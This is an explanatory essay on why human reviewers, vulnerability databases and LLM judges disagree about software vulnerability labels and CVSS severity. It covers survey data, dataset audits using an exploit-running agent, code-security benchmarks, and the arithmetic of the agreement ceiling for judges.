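If Scope is changed, impact becomes 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15, and the score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. Whether or not Scope is changed, the score cannot exceed 10 and always rounds up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0, or "none". Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

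One of the flaws in the survey was a SQL injection in the web interface of a Cisco product, CVE-2020-3184. The attacker needs an administrator's login but can then read, change and delete database records without authorization. The NVD's answers were network access, low complexity, high privileges, no user interaction, unchanged Scope and high impact on all three counts. Changing only the answer on Scope moves the flaw up a level:

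| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Exploitability | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| Score | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Level | High | Critical |

Of the 97 users who rated this flaw, 63 chose "unchanged" and 34 chose "changed". Both answers are easy to defend. The mistake is in the web interface and the damage is in the database, so the answer depends on whether the reviewer counts them as one system or two.

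Other disagreements change the score but not the severity level. Users split 59 to 39 on whether an attacker reaches a flaw in Adobe Acrobat locally or over the network. With the other reference answers fixed, the scores are 7.8 and 8.8, both high. A study that records only levels would miss this disagreement. It would also count scores of 6.9 (medium) and 7.0 (high) as a disagreement, although they differ by only 0.1.

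### Eight flaws, 196 users

Wunder and colleagues recruited people who were already using CVSS, with a median of five years' experience of it. Each participant rated four of eight flaws. The last column is the chance that two random participants would agree on the level, calculated from the counts:

| Flaw | Published level | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Two users agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
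| Reflected cross-site scripting | Medium | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Medium | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| SQL injection | High | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its software version | Medium | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat memory error | High | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Google Chrome memory error | High | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
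| Banking app doesn't verify certificates | High | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Cookie lacks a protective setting | Medium | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

Treating the two groups as one panel gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.09, far below the 0.64 that Risse and colleagues' two reviewers reached on vulnerable functions. Some of that gap comes from the choice of flaws. Almost all the ratings were medium or high, so chance agreement is about 35%, and this kappa counts near misses as full disagreement. The researchers also picked flaw types and metrics that experienced users had told them caused arguments. Experts' ratings may well differ less for vulnerabilities in general, though the chosen types include some of the most common.

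The study focused on three metrics, including Attack Vector, where users disagreed about how to rate malicious files that arrive over the internet but do their damage on the victim's computer. In the official examples, the Attack Vector is "local" for the Acrobat flaw, because the mistake is in a program that opens documents, and "network" for a similar flaw in Chrome. For the Chrome flaw, 70 users answered "network" and 29 answered "local".

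The disagreement on User Interaction was about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Reflected cross-site scripting requires the victim to follow a crafted link, and 73 of 97 users said interaction was required. Stored cross-site scripting runs code already on the site when anyone opens the page. Only 57 users said this required interaction, although the official examples count visiting the page as interaction.

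Users did worst on scope. Between 34 and 39 of them chose "changed" for each of the five flaws for which the researchers examined scope. The reference answer was "changed" for the two scripting flaws and "unchanged" for the other three, so the users' answers were almost unrelated to the reference. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing a coin 10 times.

Disputes about impact may matter more for the final severity level. Wunder and colleagues left the impact metrics out of their main analysis because they depend heavily on details that a short description omits. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw, 46 users rated the loss of confidentiality high, 42 low and 9 none. The NVD scored this flaw 5.4. Changing only the User Interaction rating gives 6.4, which is still medium. Raising confidentiality and integrity from low to high instead gives 8.7, near the top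 of the high range.

Two items on the list are arguably not vulnerabilities. Revealing a server's software version, or omitting the cookie setting, can help an attacker who has found another flaw but does no damage alone. The CVSS specification implies a score of 0 for something harmless, but fewer than 10% of users rated either item "none", and the NVD scores them 5.3 and 6.1. A judge that followed the specification would be marked wrong if it were graded against the NVD scores.

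### The same person, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues asked 59 returning participants to rate two flaws they had rated before, along with two new ones. They report that 68% gave a different severity rating. This must be the share of people who changed at least one of their two ratings, because only 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed level. FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, a summary on the website of the researchers' university, gives the rates of change for individual flaws, which range from 35% to 55%.

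The repeated ratings make it possible to compare inconsistency within one person with disagreement between people:

| Flaw | Repeated ratings | Same person chose the same level twice | Two different people chose the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 59% | 36% |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 66% | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat memory error | 27 | 56% | 50% |
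| Cookie lacks a protective setting | 27 | 44% | 32% |

Across these flaws, two people gave different ratings about 58% of the time, and one person's second rating differed from their first 43% of the time. If everyone held the same views but applied them inconsistently, we would therefore still expect about three quarters of the disagreement between people. The rest presumably comes from lasting differences, such as a stricter attitude or a different reading of Scope. The exact proportion is uncertain because the people who came back were volunteers, with only about 30 for each flaw. Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, which suggests that the group had not simply become stricter.

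A single rating is a poor record even of the reviewer's own opinion. When a judge's rating differs from it, the reviewer might also give a different rating the second time.

### Training and experience

Some security training clearly helps. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals. None had used version 3 of CVSS before. After an introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to assess 30 vulnerabilities from the CVE descriptions, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS.

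The untrained students were wrong about Attack Complexity 47% of the time, barely better than guessing between its two answers. The security students and the professionals were each wrong 35% of the time. On User Interaction, the professionals were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for each group of students. On the other metrics, the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. Most errors were one step from the reference answer.

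Among the professionals, each additional year of experience was associated with roughly 20% lower odds of an error on User Interaction and Privileges Required, but Wunder and colleagues found no effect from years of using CVSS. The studies tested different people on different metrics, and a professional can use CVSS for years without learning that they apply it differently from others. In the survey, people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who knew what the documents say about difficult cases. But all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

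Under the guidance, reviewers should rate impact for a reasonable worst case. Only 65 of the 196 users said they usually do this, while 121 said they consider a realistic scenario instead. About 30% had never read the documentation. These habits produce lasting differences in strictness that a longer description of the flaw would not remove.

In an earlier study by Holm and Afridi (2015), as summarized by Wunder and colleagues, 384 experts rated flaws under CVSS version 2, and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from the NVD's. In the 2024 study, 45% of ratings differed from the published level. The two figures are not directly comparable because version 2 had only three severity levels, which made matching easier.

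### Does the formula reflect expert opinion?

The CVSS formula looks arbitrary, and its specification doesn't explain the constants or the fifteenth power. The group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real vulnerabilities by severity. Mathematicians hired for the task then looked for an equation that would reproduce the labels. Jonathan Spring, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues had argued that the formula lacked an empirical or theoretical justification, and Spring then helped to test it.

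In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 members of the group that maintains the scoring system to compare combinations of metric answers instead of actual flaws. The 66 combinations covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. For each pair they were shown, the experts said which combination was more severe, or that the two were equal. The researchers used a voting procedure to merge the 12 rankings into one, then looked for scores that would fit this ranking while staying as close as possible to the official ones.

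The official scores needed to change by only 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the formula orders common combinations much as its maintainers would. But the experts never gave scores of their own, and the procedure was designed to select the consistent set of scores most favourable to CVSS. The 12 experts also coauthored the study and belonged to the group responsible for the formula.

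Even with the eight answers fixed, the experts disagreed with one another on an average of 22.5% of pairs. On 14.4% of pairs, two experts ranked the combinations in opposite orders. The expert whose answers differed most from the others' repeated the whole exercise and contradicted their own first answers on 27.9% of pairs. Another expert had entered every rating backwards, which the researchers noticed only because that expert's results disagreed with everyone else's 82% of the time.

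Most of the problems therefore arise when people turn a description into answers, before the formula is applied. Two reviewers who choose the same eight answers will always get the same score, and that score will be reasonably close to what the maintainers think.

### Database scores as reference labels

Vulnerability databases give each flaw a single severity rating, but people assign those ratings, and the databases are not consistent. Scoring a judge against a database therefore does not avoid human disagreement.

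Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *The Flaw Within*, searched 124,034 NVD entries for flaws with similar descriptions and different scores. They used software to group the descriptions by meaning, type of vulnerability and details such as the attacker's privileges. About 10% of the entries (12,866) were in groups with inconsistent scores. In one case, two descriptions of an overflow in Netgear devices both specified a logged-in user, but one flaw scored 6.8 (medium) and the other 7.2 (high).

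The figure of 12,866 probably overstates the number of wrong scores, because a single unusual score added every entry in its group to the count. The detection method was also only 79% accurate on a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

Sometimes correct scores look inconsistent because the descriptions are wrong. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, have identical descriptions but score 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. When the researchers read the original reports, they found three different flaws, and the scores fitted them. Somebody had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries. A judge that reads only the description can't match all three scores unless it memorized them in training.

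Different organizations also score the same flaw differently. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software vendors, open-source projects and bug bounty companies, issue CVE identifiers and often add severity scores. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared these scores with the NVD's. The two scores differed in 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 entries they used to analyse the causes. Many of the differences were small, but they were systematic. When they disagreed with the NVD, software vendors tended to score about 1.2 points higher and security researchers about 1.1 points lower, after adjustment for other factors.

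Even the matching scores may not be independent, because whoever scores second can often see the first score. The NVD was much more likely to differ from a CNA that had published first, though this varied by type of organization.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A company that distributes Linux may turn on a protection by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit, so a lower score is correct for its version. NVD analysts sometimes have to assume the worst when a description lacks information. Severity levels also depend on who assigns them, as with the flaw that Django's maintainers rated "high" and CISA rated "medium".

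A judge tuned to one source's severity scores may learn only how that source scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* reports that prediction models trained on one organization's scores could lose up to 40% of their accuracy on another's. High agreement with the NVD would therefore be weak evidence that a judge rates severity as a vendor's security team would.

Mixing versions of CVSS adds another source of error. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that versions 2 and 3 often gave different severities to the same 113 vulnerabilities. The largest gap it reports, in exploitability (averages of 8.26 and 2.89), is misleading because that part of the score goes up to 10 in version 2 and only 3.9 in version 3.

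NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the NVD, announced in April 2026 that it could no longer analyse every new CVE after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritises entries that meet certain criteria and doesn't schedule the rest for analysis unless someone requests it. It has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has already supplied one.

For many new flaws, the only score in the database will now be the CNA's. A researcher who downloads "NVD scores" from before and after April 2026 will get labels from organizations with different scoring habits, and any apparent change in a judge's accuracy may come from that switch. It will also be harder to compare two official scores for new flaws, which a model is least likely to have seen in training. Researchers can still use these scores, but they need to record who assigned each one and under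 which version of the scoring system.

### CVSS version 4 and SSVC

Version 4 of CVSS, which FIRST released in 2023, addresses some of the disputes in the survey. It drops Scope and scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. It also divides User Interaction into passive and active, so opening an infected page no longer has to be scored the same as taking a deliberate step. These changes should help, but reviewers still have to decide where one system ends and another begins. According to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the maintainers needed several meetings after the release to clarify User Interaction.

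There is little evidence yet on whether people agree more under CVSS version 4. Some researchers build other scores on top of it, which makes severity levels harder to compare. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, averages the version 4 score with a second score for risks specific to AI agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97. One threat, the reuse of a valid payment authorization, scores 8.9 (high) on CVSS, but its composite score is 6.3 (medium) with one agent and 6.7 (medium) with several. If the reference label were the composite level, a judge that rated this threat correctly under CVSS would be marked wrong.

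Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Spring and colleagues developed, replaces the score with a decision about how urgently to act. The reviewer makes this decision by answering the questions in a decision tree, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much the affected system matters to the organization. Two organizations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw, so a reference label for SSVC has to specify whose decision it is.

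Few published studies measure how often SSVC reviewers agree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found kappas of about zero between CVSS and SSVC, and also between CVSS and EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. These kappas measure agreement between systems, so they don't show that reviewers using SSVC disagree. A severe flaw in a product that nobody uses can deserve both a high CVSS score and a low priority. The low kappas are still a good reason not to score a judge of severity against decisions about urgency.

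### Why people still use CVSS

Most survey respondents knew about these problems and wanted to keep CVSS anyway. Of the 196 users, 169 (86%) agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, but 146 (74%) found CVSS useful for managing vulnerabilities and only 16 called the scores useless. Fewer than half (97) agreed that there was too much inconsistency. The survey admitted only current CVSS users, so it left out anyone who had stopped using it.

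Their view is reasonable because a company with hundreds of flaws needs a rough order in which to fix them, and ratings that usually fall within one level of each other can provide one. People also have more help in practice than the survey gave them. They often know the software, the median assessment involves three people, and 107 of the 196 users said that colleagues always or often review their scores.

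The eight answers are also useful apart from the overall score. One participant wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." If a judge returns only "critical" and a reviewer says only "high", nobody can tell why they differ. Comparing their eight answers might show that they disagree about the Cisco flaw only on whether the database is part of the same system.

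## Why do reviewers disagree, and can running the code settle it?

Running the code can settle some disagreements between reviewers, because it can show that a particular input makes a program leak data or write outside its own memory. It can't show whether an attacker could supply that input, or which of two functions should have rejected it. When Zhang and Chen had a language model agent test 35,849 functions that datasets labelled "vulnerable", 22.3% remained undecided after the agent had attacked them.

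### Five causes of disagreement

Two reviewers could disagree about `find_invoice`, the function that builds a database query by joining pieces of text, for at least five reasons:

| Cause | How the reviewers might disagree | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer error | One doesn't notice that user input can end the text value early | Showing them an attack that works |
| Missing context | They see only the function and imagine different callers | Reading the rest of the program |
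| Different strictness | Both think the callers are probably safe, but only one is willing to answer "secure" | Agreeing how much doubt is acceptable |
| Different attackers | One worries about dishonest employees, the other only about outsiders | Agreeing whom the program must resist |
| Disputed fault | One blames `find_invoice`, the other blames the caller that passed unchecked text | Agreeing on a rule for assigning fault |

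When reviewers disagree because of an error or missing context, there is a right answer that somebody can find. They can find out whether a quotation mark in the invoice number changes the query, and whether the callers check the number. Disputes about attackers and fault have no right answer until someone chooses a definition. Two people can know everything about a program and still disagree on whether a dishonest employee counts as an attacker.

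Disagreements over strictness, like the one between the two RiskyPy reviewers, fall somewhere in between. The callers are either safe or not, and more work may show which. But reviewers often have to answer before they know, and how sure they should be depends on whether a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm.

### What the function body leaves out

Missing context is very common in the datasets that researchers use to test vulnerability detectors. Risse and colleagues found that all 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable could be judged only with additional context.

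In one example from DiverseVul, a function in a machine learning library divides by `num_splits`, and the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. The function doesn't check for zero, but its callers might, in which case the crash can't happen.

For 73 of the 151 functions, the missing information was in another function that the code relied on. For 64, it was in the values that callers passed in. The other 14 depended on global settings, type definitions or the system running the program.

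The reviewers also took 90 functions labelled "secure", 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. One of these functions copies settings from one record to another and crashes if the surrounding program passes it a null pointer, an address that points to nothing.

That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because many C functions crash when they receive a null pointer, and programmers often rely on callers not to send one. The finding about the 151 vulnerable functions also depends on a demanding standard, which was whether the function alone was enough to identify the flaw accurately. If a project instead required every function to check its own inputs, a reviewer could fault the division by `num_splits` without looking at any callers.

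Still, a reviewer or judge who has to answer yes or no from a function alone is partly guessing about the rest of the program. Risse and colleagues suggest letting a detector abstain, or asking it for the condition under which the function would be vulnerable. Stating the condition seems especially useful when reviewers disagree, because two people who split between "vulnerable" and "secure" might well both accept "vulnerable if a caller can pass zero".

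Detectors nevertheless score well on some of these datasets, possibly for reasons that have little to do with security. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. On BigVul, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. It did badly on DiverseVul (0.11 against 0.48), so not every dataset has such easy clues. The BigVul result means that high agreement with that dataset's labels is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a vulnerability, although it doesn't prove that published detectors rely on word frequencies.

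### From an old program to the function at fault

Running the whole program supplies much of the missing context. Zhang and Chen's method, VulValidate, uses an agent for this, Claude Opus 5.0, which can edit files, build software and run it. The Zstandard commit, where one fix led BigVul to label four functions vulnerable, is a good example of how it works.

The agent first rebuilds the program as it was just before the fix. It also compares the dataset's copy of each function with the original, because the copies are sometimes incomplete. One BigVul entry has only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access is in the missing lines, so the copy runs without error, and a reviewer who saw only the copy could reasonably call it secure.

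Next, the agent reads the fix and plans an attack. For Zstandard, it suspected that a function called `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote a byte of output before checking that there was room for it. To catch such a write, it used AddressSanitizer, which reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Without the tool, the byte would overwrite whatever came next in memory and the program would keep running without reporting an error.

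The agent needed three attempts to trigger the flaw. In the first, AddressSanitizer reported an error, but the agent's own test program had made the bad write and none of the library's code had run. A careless auditor could have counted this error as proof of the flaw. The second attempt searched for an output buffer size that would expose the flaw, and the third used an input that made the library itself write past the end of the buffer.

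The agent then replayed the same input with the same settings on the versions before and after the fix. The old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned a "buffer too small" error.

The last step is to decide which function is at fault. According to the error report, `ZSTD_buildCTable` made the write, so the agent confirmed its label. One of the other three functions had called it, and the other two weren't in the chain of calls that led to the error. All three ran several times, including their disputed lines, without causing an error themselves, and the agent rejected their labels.

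The test also revealed a problem with the public record, which classifies the flaw as a race condition, a mistake in the timing of simultaneous operations. The agent found a missing size check. A reviewer who trusted the record could have read the right function but looked for a timing mistake.

This fault was fairly easy to attribute because the maintainers added the missing check to the function that made the write. If they had added it to the caller instead, the unpatched code would still have written the byte to the same place, and reviewers could reasonably have disagreed about which function was vulnerable. A test can show where a bad write happens, but reviewers need a rule to decide which function should have prevented it.

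VulValidate requires more than a failed attack to reject a label. The agent must show, among other things, that the function ran, that the disputed line ran, and that the tool in use could have detected the suspected flaw. It must also record how widely it searched and explain from the source code why the function is not at fault. If any of this is missing, the label stays undecided.

### What happened to 35,849 labels

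Zhang and Chen applied the method to every function labelled "vulnerable" in three datasets. It took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost about $60,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label rejected | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
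| No usable test | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Functions | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

PrimeVul probably does so well because its creators had already tightened the labelling rules. The agent upheld 48% of the BigVul labels it could decide, which is between the 39% that Risse and colleagues accepted and the 54% that Croft and colleagues accepted.

The audit is stronger for leaving those 7,981 functions undecided, because an ordinary dataset would have forced each of them into one class or the other. But the undecided share also suggests that tests may not be able to replace reviewers. The agent left more than a fifth of the cases undecided even though it had the fix and usually a description of the flaw, and code that nobody has analysed before will often be harder to settle.

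Both researchers reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions, drawn at random from the labels it had confirmed or rejected. They read the source code, inputs and logs without being told what the agent had decided, and discussed any disagreements. Their consensus supported 273 of 300 confirmations (91%) and 272 of 281 rejections (97%). In the remaining 36 cases, the evidence contradicted the agent in 12 and was insufficient in 24.

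Some of the mistakes were about what was at fault. In one, the program crashed in a caller before the labelled function had received the dangerous input. In another, the agent rejected a label because the flaw appeared both before and after the fix, but this meant only that the fix hadn't worked.

These results are good, but the reviewers judged only whether the agent's evidence supported a decision and did not investigate each function from the beginning. The blinding was probably weak, since a log that ends in a memory error inside the labelled function reveals the answer. Both reviewers had also helped write the criteria, and the sample included none of the undecided functions.

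The comparison with earlier human labels is a tougher test, because those reviewers had worked independently with their own definitions:

| Comparison | Functions both decided | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, BigVul | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues, BigVul | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |

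On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the agent because it leaves out the functions the agent couldn't decide.

Most of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul come from differing definitions. In 17 of the 21, the agent confirmed a defect in a function that the human reviewers had called secure. In seven of these, the reviewers had attributed the reported vulnerability to a different function in the same commit, and in the other ten they had decided that the commit wasn't a security fix. The agent's rules allow it to confirm any real defect in the function, even if it isn't the one in the CVE record, so both sides could be right in all 17 cases.

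Some of the disagreements with Croft and colleagues look more like reviewer error. The agent rejected 11 labels that they had accepted, and ten of these had a recorded explanation, such as a change to test code or to spaces and line breaks alone, which can't have repaired the function. But the agent rejected one function that both human teams had called vulnerable, and it is hard to say who was right.

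The 78% agreement on DiverseVul may not hold beyond the 100 labels that Risse and colleagues checked. The agent rejected 28 of those labels, but only 11% of labels in the dataset as a whole. It left 13 of the 100 unresolved, compared with about a third of the dataset. Risse and colleagues chose their functions at random, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Benchmarks that attack the code

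An audit of old code can use the fix as a guide, but code that a language model has just written has no fix. Some benchmarks therefore use programming tasks with attacks prepared in advance. They run whatever program the model writes and label it vulnerable if an attack succeeds.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write the server side of small web applications. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. One application is a calculator. The easiest way to write it is to pass the user's text to a command that runs it as code, which lets an attacker send a malicious program instead of a sum. The benchmark starts each application in an isolated container, checks that it works, and then sends it attacks written by security experts. The attacks use only the application's public interface and, for some flaws, the files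 and database it leaves behind, so the same attack can test an application written in any programming language.

A successful attack is very strong evidence that the application is vulnerable. If every attack fails, the application may still have a flaw that the experts didn't think of. Vero and colleagues therefore describe the share of applications that withstand every attack as an upper bound on the share that are secure.

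Later work has lowered that bound. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new attacks for the same applications, and these caught vulnerabilities that the experts' attacks had missed. Their system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. But a language model creates both versions and decides whether the attack gave the correct result on each. So although the final label comes from running code, it still depends partly on a model's judgement, which matters if the label is meant to test a model's judgement.

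*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses people for that step. Each of its 119 tasks comes with a secure solution and at least one that works but is insecure, and the security tests must distinguish between them. The tests check the program's behavior. For example, a program that should resist overload must finish within a time limit, AddressSanitizer detects invalid memory access, and a test for SQL injection checks whether the data is still intact.

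Peng and colleagues contrast this with CodeQL, a widely used static analyzer. In a task that redirects visitors to a web address, CodeQL's rule flagged two insecure ways of checking the address. It missed two others that were only slightly different, and it wrongly flagged a secure solution. A test that tries a malicious address checks whether the code redirects to it, however the programmer wrote the check.

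In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 98 cases from real vulnerabilities at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In one, a model must repair a function that measures network delay by running `ping` on an address from the user. Eight security tests each try to inject a second command that creates a file, then check whether the file exists.

The unrepaired function in this case shows how little a failed attack proves. It puts the user's address inside single quotation marks, so the system treats semicolons, line breaks and most other tricks as ordinary text. Seven of the eight attacks would fail, and only the one that contains a single quotation mark can break out. Even this attack creates its file only if the `ping` succeeds first, so in a container that blocked network tests, all eight would fail and the function would appear secure.

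SecCodeBench-V2 still uses judges for weak cryptography, passwords written into code, and information leaks, which seem to make up about six of the 98 cases. A program with weak cryptography usually runs exactly like one with strong cryptography, so ordinary tests don't detect the difference. Several models assess the code separately, and the majority decides.

In one of these cases, the model has to improve a configuration file that contains a database password. The judges are instructed to mark the file unsafe if the database username or password appears in plain text. This rule leaves much less room for disagreement than an open verdict would. Many reviewers would accept a file that hid the password but still showed the username `root`, yet it would fail under this rule. Even if the judges agreed closely, that would not show that this strict definition of unsafe was a good one.

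Tests can catch some weaknesses that don't affect how a program runs and would otherwise be left to a judge. BaxBench, for example, searches an application's database for unencrypted secrets and tries to crack its stored passwords. Somebody has to think of such a test and write it, though, so using a judge may take less work for a handful of cases.

### What a test result leaves open

Tests often produce no answer, which is easy to overlook in a table of results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used tests from *BaxBench* to examine whether giving models explicit security requirements leads to safer code. In one run, 10 of the 28 applications had no complete security result. Attacks succeeded against 3 of the other 18 (17%). Depending on the 10 incomplete results, the total could have been anywhere from 3 to 13 of the 28 applications (11% to 46%).

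A crash is also not necessarily a vulnerability. Zhang and Chen use "confirmed" to mean that the function has a real defect, not that an attacker can reach it. When the agent can't build the whole project, it may compile the function separately and supply the inputs from a test program. It tries to preserve the conditions under which real callers would use the function, but if it gets them wrong, it can trigger a crash that would never happen in the product, which is the same problem as with `num_splits`.

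The absence of a crash also doesn't show that a flaw has been fixed. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Northwestern University researchers of AI repairs to 112 security bugs. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its repairs passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers only about 61% of the time. Some repairs block one route to the crash and leave the flaw in place. Others go too far, like a patch for the programming language PHP that rejected valid inputs. The maintainers' tests catch both kinds of bad repair, so failing them doesn't always mean that the program is still vulnerable.

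Finally, someone has to decide which attacks count before any test can be run. BaxBench mostly assumes an attacker who can only send requests to the application. Its check for badly stored passwords assumes a different attacker, because weak storage matters mainly when someone gets hold of the database. Both assumptions are sensible, but a reviewer who considered only the first kind of attacker could call an application that stores passwords badly secure, and running it again would not prove them wrong.

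The practical remedy is to write the assumption down. CWEval's task descriptions make clear when a value comes from a user, for example by stating that the web address in the redirect task is user-provided. If `find_invoice` came with a note that `number` comes directly from a public web form, two reviewers would no longer have to guess what calls it, and an attack that returned every customer's invoices would settle their disagreement.

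## What ceiling does reviewer disagreement set on a judge?

When two reviewers agree on only 66% of programs, a judge's average agreement with them can still reach 83%, because its answer has to match one of them on every program they dispute. That 83% is the agreement ceiling. A judge that was right about every program would probably score a few points lower, because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake and a judge gets credit only if it repeats that mistake.

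The 66% comes from the validation of the RiskyPy judge, which is small enough to reconstruct almost program by program.

### Fifty programs, two reviewers and a judge

RiskyPy's judge, GPT-5.1, gives open verdicts on Python programs written by other models. It counts a program as secure if the code contains no vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. For *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, two reviewers independently applied the same definition to 50 randomly chosen programs. The paper describes them as experts in software engineering, not security, with eight and seven years of experience.

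They agreed on 33 programs (66%), which gives a kappa of 0.361. The first reviewer called 30 programs secure and the second only 17. In 15 of their 17 disputes, the first said "secure" and the second "insecure". Only one table fits these counts:

| | Second reviewer: secure | Second reviewer: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First reviewer: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
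| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The judge matched the first reviewer on 37 programs (74%) and the second on 36 (72%). The paper does not break the judge's verdicts down any further, but its kappas are precise enough to recover them:

| Reviewers' answers | Programs | Judge: secure | Judge: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secure | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Only the first says secure | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Only the second says secure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
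| Both insecure | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 50 | 29 | 21 |

The judge disagreed with both reviewers on five programs. It passed four that both had rejected, which is 22% of the 18 programs both considered insecure. Passing insecure code is the more serious error in a study of whether a technique makes generated code safer, but the judge's overall agreement of 73% doesn't show how often this happened.

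The table also shows how much a benchmark's results depend on who assesses the code. The first reviewer rated 60% of these 50 programs as secure, the second 34% and the judge 58%.

As evidence for the judge, the paper reports that it agreed with each reviewer more often than they agreed with each other, which is true but not hard to achieve. The paper also reports that on the 17 disputed programs the judge matched one reviewer nine times and the other eight, so its labels "fall within the range of disagreement between the two annotators". They could hardly have fallen outside it, because with only two possible answers the judge had to match exactly one reviewer on each program. A coin would also have split the programs about evenly. The even split does show that the judge didn't simply adopt one reviewer's standard, since a judge that always answered "secure" would have split them 15 to 2.

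### Why reviewers' agreement is not the ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that software cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quoted six papers that made this claim without citing evidence. A professional literature search service couldn't find any evidence for it either. Boguslav and Cohen did find 20 language-processing systems that had scored higher than the agreement between the people who labelled the data. Some of those comparisons may use different measures, such as F1 for the system and kappa for the people, so the 20 systems are weaker evidence against the assumption than they appear.

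For two reviewers, though, arithmetic settles the question. Let p be the share of programs on which they agree. A judge can match both reviewers on those programs, and on the rest it can match only one of the two. Its average agreement with them can therefore be as high as:

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

For RiskyPy, the ceiling is (1 + 0.66)/2, or 83%. A judge could match both reviewers on each of the 33 undisputed programs and one reviewer on each of the 17 disputed ones, for 83 matches out of 100. The actual judge scored 73 because it got five undisputed programs wrong and lost two matches on each. Its verdicts on the disputed programs did not affect its average, since either verdict would have matched exactly one reviewer.

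This is why agreeing with reviewers more than they agree with each other is a low bar. If the RiskyPy judge had disagreed with both reviewers on eight of the 33 undisputed programs, its average agreement with them would still have been 67%, above their 66% agreement with each other. Few people would trust a judge that got about a quarter of the undisputed programs wrong.

Researchers still use this kind of comparison to justify judges. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels that combine five experts' answers. On one question, the judge's kappa was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The paper cites similar results on all three questions to support using the judges at scale. But a combined label is usually easier to agree with than one person's label.

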